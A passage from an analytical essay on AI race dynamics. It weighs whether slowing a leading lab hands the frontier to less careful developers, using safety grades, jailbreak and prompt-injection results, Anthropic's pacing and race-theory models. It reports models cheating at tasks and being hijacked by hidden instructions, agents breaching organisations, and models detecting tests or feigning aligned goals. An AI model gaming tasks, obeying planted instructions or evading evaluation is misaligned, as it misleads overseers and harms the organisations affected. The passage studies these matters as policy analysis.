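2. **Staged access.** Ministries and trusted companies get the model first and use it to repair their own systems. The public gets a restricted version later.
3. **Secrecy.** The state keeps the full model for itself.

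Three of the writers thought staged access at least as likely as little intervention. They put staged access at 65%, 45% and 45%, and little intervention at 20%, 35% and 45%, respectively. The fourth thought secrecy most likely, at 45%.

These are guesses by people who follow Chinese policy closely, but their reasoning is plausible. One of them argues that the benefits to China of publishing a powerful model are diffuse, such as goodwill abroad, while the harms would fall on a security service that does not want its opponents to have new hacking tools. Chinese companies also need revenue, and some have begun to keep models closed so they can charge for them.

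Staged access would resemble what Anthropic did with Mythos. Secrecy would keep the model away from criminals but give the Chinese state an advantage, the danger Amodei and Bessent fear most. Both become more likely when a model is powerful enough to be dangerous, which weakens the warning that China would take the frontier and then give dangerous models to everyone.

American restraint is not all voluntary either. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked it to. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the White House had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. One Senate bill would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Such requirements would apply to whichever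 American company was in front, so they reduce how much a change of leader within the US could matter.

### How the American companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that if one laboratory slows alone, much depends on which American company overtakes it. The overall scores use the American grade scale, where an A is worth 4.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
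|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, so nationality does help predict a company's score. But the American companies' scores span 2.01 points, nearly twice the difference between the two averages. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. If xAI replaced Anthropic as the leader, the leader's score would fall slightly more than if Z.ai did.

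The index has some weaknesses as a measure of care. It gives credit for answering the institute's survey and for signing a public statement on superintelligence, and neither makes a model safer. The four companies that did not answer the survey have the four lowest scores, so some of their bad grades may reflect the missing answers. Mistral told AFP that the framework does not suit the way it develops AI. One indicator is how well a developer prevents users from training away its safeguards. This is bound to count against open-weight models, though that seems fair if misuse is the worry. Moonshot, which makes the most capable Chinese models in the October rankings, is not in the index.

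A high rank does not mean that a company meets a high standard. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful systems. The reviewers also criticised the four highest-ranked companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Tests of the models themselves show larger differences between the leading American companies. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI tried the same 1,500 attacks on each of four models and counted those that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 successful attacks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's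 GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a successful attack cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two it would have cost more than $14,200, the amount FAR.AI spent without finding any.

Two newer tests measured how often models cheat at tasks. Gray Swan (2026) put the rate at 0.7% to 9.5% for recent Anthropic and OpenAI models. Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gray Swan sells safety testing to AI laboratories but says it pays for its public tests itself. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, got a similar ranking from its CheatBench test. The probability of cheating was 78% for Grok, 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on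 the test, said that simple instructions sometimes reduce cheating, so the rates might be lower in everyday use.

Google's newest models did well on a different Gray Swan test, which measured how often hidden malicious instructions took over a model. The attacks succeeded about 2% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The worst result Fakti.bg reports was 94.3%, for a Nemotron model from the American company Nvidia, which had helped Gray Swan develop some of its other tests. Nemotron is an open-weight family, and *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worst overall.

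Even the companies with the best results have lost control of their agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic itself disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information and the Chinese companies D or D-, so a lack of similar reports from China would not be very reassuring.

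### Which changes of leader would matter

If Anthropic slowed alone and OpenAI passed it, there is little evidence that the new leader would be less careful. The two companies have similar grades, neither failed FAR.AI's test, and both have cheating rates well below those of Google and xAI. If OpenAI slowed and Anthropic passed it, the new leader would have slightly better grades than the old one.

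It is harder to say whether Google is less careful. Its policies got about the same grade as OpenAI's, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had much weaker safeguards than its rivals, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often. Google has since released Gemini 4, which may have stronger safeguards and cheat less. I would not give this difference much weight in the reply, but someone worried about misuse could reasonably prefer that OpenAI or Anthropic lead.

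The premise that the developers who would take over are less careful is well supported for xAI, although xAI was not among the leaders in the autumn rankings. It is also fairly well supported for the main Chinese developers as they behave today, especially DeepSeek. The evidence is weaker for a Chinese company that had reached the frontier, because Beijing might by then control access to the company's models more tightly than Washington controls access to American ones.

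The argument that the developers who would take over are less careful is strongest for open-weight developers of any nationality. Even if such a developer's testing and refusals were as good as Anthropic's, they would not restrict the people who downloaded its model.

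## Whether leaders spend their lead on safety

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI are more careful than the developers that would overtake them, their lead makes nobody safer unless they use it to work on safety. A company seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer could spend some of those months making its next model safe, or it could use them to extend its lead or win customers.

### What counts as spending a lead

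A developer can spend a lead on safety in at least four ways:

- It can delay training, using or releasing a model until its safety work has caught up.
- It can move staff and computing power from making models more capable to making them safer.
- It can give defenders early access to a dangerous capability, so that they can prepare before attackers have it.
- It can improve the rules or methods that the whole industry uses, for example by publishing information that also helps its rivals.

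A developer can use its lead to get further ahead instead of spending it on safety. It can use its best model to build a better one, or sell access to that model and buy more computing power with the revenue.

Some actions improve safety and also help the company's business. Anthropic offers its business customers Claude Security, which finds flaws in their code. This makes them safer and also gives them a reason to stay with Anthropic. One way to judge such cases is to ask whether the company released a model later, or ended up with less money, than it could have. A company that delays a model because it has run out of chips, or adds a filter that its customers would have insisted on anyway, hasn't spent any of its lead.

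### What the Mythos hold achieved

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos is the best example of a developer giving defenders early access. In early April 2026 the company announced Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations used Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a model as good. Amodei says that holding the model back used up much of Anthropic's lead, which was several months.

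Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives a later total of more than 33,000 serious flaws that defenders found with Claude.

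Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and by 22 May most of the serious flaws it had found were still far from fixed.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or by Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
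| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without checking them first, at the maintainers' request. Only about one in seven of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic says that it was still early in the 90 days maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, and that it may have missed some patches. But it also concedes that maintainers, many of them volunteers, are overloaded. Some asked it to send fewer reports. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster, using Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

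In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also found it suspicious that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

The 90-day custom partly answers the last complaint, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Schneier's claim about other models is harder to assess. The UK's AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks, but attacking a network is a different skill from finding mistakes in code. Mozilla's results are more relevant, although its engineers may have searched harder the second time. If Schneier is right, defenders could have done much of this work with models already on sale, and the hold helped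 them less than Anthropic suggests.

The length of the head start also depends on the attacker. Defenders had a few weeks at most against a criminal who could get round the safeguards of GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview in hacking ability. They had longer against an attacker who had to wait for an open-weight model, because Kimi K3 was still well short of Mythos in July. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. On that forecast, the first partners had a head start of eight to 14 months before the capability spread widely. The secrecy was also imperfect. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

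An extra month has fairly clear value here because it gives maintainers time to fix more flaws. For a flaw found in mid-April, the 90 days ran until mid-July, but Anthropic ended the hold in June.

Anthropic also needed the time to build filters against misuse. On 2 June it wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public that month, and its filters held up well in FAR.AI's tests, though we cannot tell how much of the work on them Anthropic did during the hold.

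### What Anthropic is doing with the November delay

Anthropic says it is using its latest delay to protect its weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it.

The clearest sacrifice is in staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models for users) teams. The company is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

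The people moved to safety work would otherwise have made Claude more capable or cheaper to run, so moving them did mean giving something up. But a pretraining team has less to do while pretraining is on hold, so lending out its members then is a smaller sacrifice. The moves would be stronger evidence if these people were still working on safety after training began.

Much of the work is on security. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computers that few people can access. It plans to move more of its research into similar environments and is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own.

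Stronger security also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, since a thief who copied the weights would catch up with the company. It still counts as safety work, because a stolen model would come without the filters that Anthropic runs alongside it. It also bears on the ratchet objection, because it makes it harder for followers to obtain what the leader has built.

The alignment work does less to serve Anthropic's own interests. The company is revising its pretraining data and the practice tasks it uses in reinforcement learning. Before it adopts an important new training method, it also checks whether the method would make models less safe or harder to monitor. A company in a hurry could easily skip these checks, because a method that makes a model more capable but harder to monitor would look like a success in most product tests.

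### The two-week wait

According to Mynavi News, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, which gives people time to study the new model. Safety research using the model can begin once Anthropic has checked that it is safe to use internally. Amodei calls the rule a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend.

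The wait slows research very little. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 10% faster than the previous one. Two weeks without it would then set them back 10% of 14 days, or about a day and a half of work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set them back six to nine days. The loss would be much larger if models became able to do most of the research themselves, since a new model might then double the researchers' speed.

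How often the rule applies depends on how often Anthropic finishes a model that advances the frontier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released when METR reported on them. If the rule had applied to all three, researchers would have waited for about a third of those four months. Under a 60-to-90-day rule, if Anthropic kept finishing models at that rate, researchers would always be working with a model one to three versions old.

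The short wait is mainly useful as a trial. Anthropic can find out what people can learn about a model in two weeks, and whether researchers can keep safety work separate from capability work. If an investigation found a serious problem with the new model on day ten, the company would at least not have started using that model to build its successor.

### Rules and shared methods

Amodei's "Race to the Top" is a theory about improving the industry's methods. In his second pacing essay, he describes trying to advance it through hiring. When a recruit says they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so.

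thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false picture of what recruits care about. He also thinks Anthropic's practices are far from good enough, so copying them would not justify a race. And the method does not clearly require a lead. Amodei himself says that it works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in first place.

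OpenAI recently gave up something more concrete when it published its internal perplexity figures, which show competitors where it stands. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures cover only pretraining and so miss at least half of what makes a model capable. They show little progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 was far more useful, and then a large leap by GPT-6.2. Publishing the figures probably hurt OpenAI much less than a delay would have.

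Lobbying is a doubtful case of spending a lead on safety, because a leader can propose rules that suit it. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill to Congress, which Tech Trenches contrasts with Amodei's November essay. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have sought to halt a model, and it would have had to ask a federal judge in Washington and show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure and outside evaluation. In November, Amodei called for a federal law that mostly left states free to go further. The November version would constrain Anthropic considerably more, but Tech Trenches notes that the essay named no bill, sponsor or committee for its proposed speed limit.

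### How much computing power goes to safety

The share of its money, staff and computing power that a company gives to safety would be better evidence than any single project. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that the draft prospectus they saw did not disclose how much Anthropic spent on safety research. In the draft, the company called the returns on that spending unclear and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety.

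Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

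A low share of computing power doesn't necessarily mean a low share of effort. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a huge model. A team of 50 people might spend a year examining one model on a modest number of chips. Knowing the share of staff who work on safety would help, but it can't be calculated from the reported staff moves, which leave out how many people already worked on safety. One week in July is also weak evidence of what Anthropic did in the rest of the year.

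We can make a rough estimate of what a larger share would cost. The Institute for Progress' conversion, in which each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months, gives the lead that a company would lose by raising safety's share from 6% to *p*:

3.25 × log₂(0.94 / (1 − p)) months

| Safety's share of research computing power | Lead given up |
|---|---|
| 6% | none |
| 12% | 9 days |
| 20% | 3 weeks |
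| 50% | 3 months |

So Anthropic could more than triple the share and lose only about half as much time as it did with its six-week delay. The estimate is crude because the conversion comes from comparing leading American and Chinese laboratories, and because it leaves out staff, who may be harder to replace than chips. But it suggests that competition alone does not explain a share as low as 6%, since even a company two months ahead of the next American company would still be ahead after raising its share to 20%.

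Safety researchers may have no good use for three times as much computing power. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects its numbers would shift if developers coordinated on pacing. Anthropic therefore seems to think it would allocate its resources differently under less pressure.

OpenAI's experience shows why a promise of computing power needs checking. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on aligning superintelligence and promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never come close to providing this and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. By the time of the report, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, said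 his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have given less than the 20% figure suggests, because that figure applied only to the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. If its computing power later grew tenfold, the same number of chips would be only 2% of the total.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. If the report was right, OpenAI was cutting time from safety testing to release models sooner, the opposite of spending a lead on safety. The report is a poor guide to OpenAI's current practice, since the company paused training and shelved a model in 2026, but it shows how quickly a developer's practice can change when it feels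 under pressure.

### Twice as fast as the year before

The strongest evidence that leaders reinvest is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR compared October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times.

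The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research, but is very unsure of this number. METR is more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speedup.

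METR also found reasons to doubt its estimate. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But the speedup may continue as AI takes over more of the research. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, though Infobae notes that METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

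The November delay offsets only part of a speedup of this size. If Anthropic works at double its old speed for 46 weeks and stops completely for six, it makes 1.77 times as much progress in a year as it used to. With METR's low figure of 1.3, it would still make 1.15 times as much. These calculations overstate the effect of the delay, because smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic has slowed compared with what it could have done, which is the comparison that matters for spending a lead. But a policymaker who wanted more time before dangerous capabilities arrive would have less than a year ago.

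The speedup does not show that Anthropic neglects safety, because a company that automates its research can do more safety work and more capability work at once. The 12% figure suggests that safety gets a larger share of AI's labour than of research computing power as a whole. But new models also arrive sooner, so if both kinds of work double in speed, researchers do the same amount of safety work per model as before.

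Anthropic's business plans point towards reinvestment. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the public prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. Wang and Soni report that an earlier draft of the prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, which raised another $81 billion. But it has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, so it could not rely on its savings alone while it waited.

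### Whether extra months make models safer

Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk depends on how researchers would use the time. Some safety work needs stronger models than researchers have, which is why Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. Mozilla's engineers likewise found far more flaws once they had Mythos. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic makes a general version of this argument to investors, saying it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, although more powerful AI is also more likely to act in unexpected ways.

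If all safety work were like this, the best plan would be to train a strong model and then wait before going further. Stopping before training it would leave researchers with nothing new to study. The 14-day wait follows this plan on a small scale. The Mythos hold only partly followed it, because Anthropic kept developing other models while outsiders waited for Mythos.

But other safety work has to come before training. A company cannot protect weights after someone has stolen them, and a training task that rewards cheating does its damage during training. Anthropic says it is using the November delay for this kind of work, so a delay before training seems reasonable even though researchers have no new model to examine.

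Tests may also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic warned investors that its models may detect when they are being tested, which limits the company's ability to judge whether they are safe. It added that models sometimes develop abilities that nobody discovers until after release. Running the same tests for six more months would do little to solve either problem. Developers would need better methods, such as ways to examine what happens inside a model, and nobody knows how long those will take to develop.

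An important question is whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers. AI should help a good deal with safety work of this kind, such as finding bugs. It may help less with questions like whether a model is only pretending to share its developer's goals, where researchers have no answer to check against. If so, safety work will fall further behind capability research each year unless companies give it a larger share of staff and computing power, and each month of delay will be worth more.

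The Institute for Progress also prefers to change what companies work on. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. If automated research passes a dangerous threshold, they want governments to give companies incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They would also extend America's lead over China to give developers more time to manage the risks. Both recommendations are needed, because a longer lead allows companies to be more careful without giving them a reason to be.

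Amodei's figure of a year or two is a judgement, but he has unusually good information and it seems plausible. A year or two is also much longer than anything a leader has tried, including the four-month hold on Mythos.

### Restraint that outsiders cannot check

Most of the evidence that leading developers spend their lead on safety comes from the developers themselves. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about the 14-day wait. The rule exempts safety work, Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and Amodei's essay does not say that anyone will record which projects used the new model. Amodei also writes in the essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

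Anthropic has loosened commitments before. Its first safety policy, in September 2023, classed models by how dangerous they were and promised to define each level of precautions before reaching the one below it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully defining the fourth, as it had promised to do. Anthropic answered that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024 and that a marked-up copy on its website showed the change. The change was therefore public, but few people outside the company would have noticed it.

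Outside reviewers have helped somewhat. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions, and that it overlooked the possibility of a substantial speedup. Six months later METR reported a doubling, based on much better access to the company's data. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting back a reviewer that had criticised it.

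That second report also shows how limited such a check can be, because Anthropic redacted much of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This worry is reasonable, and anyone who accepts the ratchet objection should share it. But because of the redactions, the public has to trust METR's judgement about how fast Anthropic is moving.

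Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent for long. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas AI companies invite their evaluators. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's investors did, the evaluators would have a reason to please those investors, and if they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

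Evaluators could still check some measures that leave little room for judgement. Anthropic plans to let them monitor, for example, the share of computing power that goes to safety. If the evaluators published that share for the months before, during and after the November delay, outsiders could see whether Anthropic had shifted computing power to safety work or had only postponed a start date.

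## Why developers make their restraint depend on their rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety policies that let them take fewer precautions, or decline to pause, because of what their rivals are doing. Researchers who model technology races have shown why a company might want such a condition. Their models also imply that a leader is sometimes better off slowing down even when its rival doesn't.

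### How much safety a lead allows

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team can therefore make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

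The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. The teams don't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. Cutting safety is worth it for the follower when

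s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to

s > Δ / e

To stay in front, the leader has to keep its safety level at or below its lead divided by the enmity between teams, Δ/*e*, which is also the limit Armstrong and colleagues give. If Δ is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe and still stay in front. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.3 can have a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the limit to 0.6.

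If a developer would save a year by dropping every precaution, a seven-month lead over Chinese developers is a Δ of 0.58, and a two-month lead over an American rival is 0.17. With maximum enmity, these are also the highest safety levels the leader can justify. But if American companies mind losing to each other only a quarter as much, the leader can justify a safety level of 0.67 against its American rival, which is higher than the level against Chinese developers even though the lead is shorter.

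The follower in this model takes more risk only because it is behind, not because it is careless by nature. Suppose enmity is at its maximum and a leader that is ahead by 0.3 insists on complete safety. The follower has to cut its safety only to just under 0.7 to win, so the chance of disaster is about 30%. If the leader had cut its own safety to 0.3 to stay in front, the chance would have been 70%. The leader prefers to win, but bystanders would be safer if it lost. This is true whenever the lead, Δ, is less than *e*/(1 + *e*), which is 0.5 with maximum enmity.

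The result holds only if the follower cuts no more safety than it must. Suppose instead that the follower has a safety of 0.2 whatever the leader does. The leader can then stay ahead with a safety of just under 0.5, and the chance of disaster is about 50%. If the follower wins, the chance is 80%. So the claim that less careful developers would take over is a much better argument for racing if those developers are careless regardless of their position than if they are careless because they are behind.

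### More competitors and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk before anyone knows who will lead. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. With maximum enmity and a µ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
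| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they shrink the gap between first and second place. The average gap is µ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, so when µ is 2 it is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

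Information raises the risk because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. A team that knows nothing must choose a level of safety that works on average. With two teams and a µ of 2, cutting safety by a percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by at most half a point. Because the team already wins half the time, the cut also adds half a point of risk, so the team gains nothing. AI companies today can read each other's benchmark scores within days, so they are probably closest to the bottom row.

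In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, economists at the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, also find that competition adds to the risk. In their theoretical model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and artificial general intelligence is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. The model does not use data on what real companies spend.

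They also find that firms can expect to gain from reaching the goal only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. Below the critical level, giving each firm more resources can also reduce the risk, because the firm can spend more on safety as well as speed.

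Fewer developers is better in both models, which is what the smaller companies that object to a freeze fear. But the Chicago model also gives a reason to doubt that followers would keep their old pace. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less reason to hurry.

Google did not slow down in the autumn of 2026. This is only weak evidence against the model, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not bound themselves to stay slow.

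### When the leader pauses and the laggard sprints

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states towards superintelligence. Most of the researchers work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

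Each state chooses to race or to pause. A racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and a pausing state never does. In the equations, a state that pauses can still win, so it is more like a developer that goes slowly enough to be safe than one that stops.

Four parameters determine what the states do:

- **Capability gap.** This is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
- **Winner's advantage (W).** This runs from 0, where losing to a safe winner costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
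- **Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C).** A safe win is worth 1, and C can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can outweigh anything a state could win.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ).** This is how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can. When σ is high, neither a lead nor a sprint changes the odds much.

Depending on these values, the states end up in one of four situations:

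- **Safe Harmony.** Both pause.
- **Trust.** Each prefers to pause if the other pauses, but races if it expects the other to race.
- **Preemption.** Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion is what people have in mind when they warn that less careful developers will catch up if careful ones slow down. An example shows what each side gains from its choice. Let W be 1, σ be 0.1 and the capability gap be 0.2. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins 88% of the time. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. With C at 2, Roussel and colleagues' equations give these payoffs, with the leader's first:

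| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The laggard does better by racing and the leader does better by pausing, whatever the other does. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning, but it also cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to about 6%.

So the warning can be accurate about what the laggard will do and still be bad advice for the leader. A laggard racing at full speed gives the leader a reason to race only under Preemption, which in this example means C is below 1.35. Anyone who tells a leader to keep racing because its rival will not stop also needs to argue that a catastrophe would not be much worse than losing.

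Subversion ends in Safe Harmony when the laggard decides to pause as well. If P is the leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice, the laggard pauses in response to a pausing leader when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15 / σ)) × P − 1

In the example, the right-hand side is 3.56, so the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to believe that losing control would be that bad. The threshold falls to 2.19 if W is 0.7, for example because the winner has agreed to share the benefits. It falls to 1.57 if W stays at 1 but σ doubles to 0.2, because sprinting then improves the laggard's chances less.

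A longer lead does not make the laggard stop. If the gap grows to 0.5, the threshold rises to 4.14, but a sprinting laggard then wins only 3% of the time, so its sprint is much less dangerous.

The model assumes that the states choose once and agree about C. But a laggard may worry less than the leader about losing control, and keep sprinting for longer. Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the British safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence predates the second Trump administration, which has been far more hostile to slowing down.

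Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China, the laggard, does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush to get there first could provoke China to start racing.

### Whether racing pays

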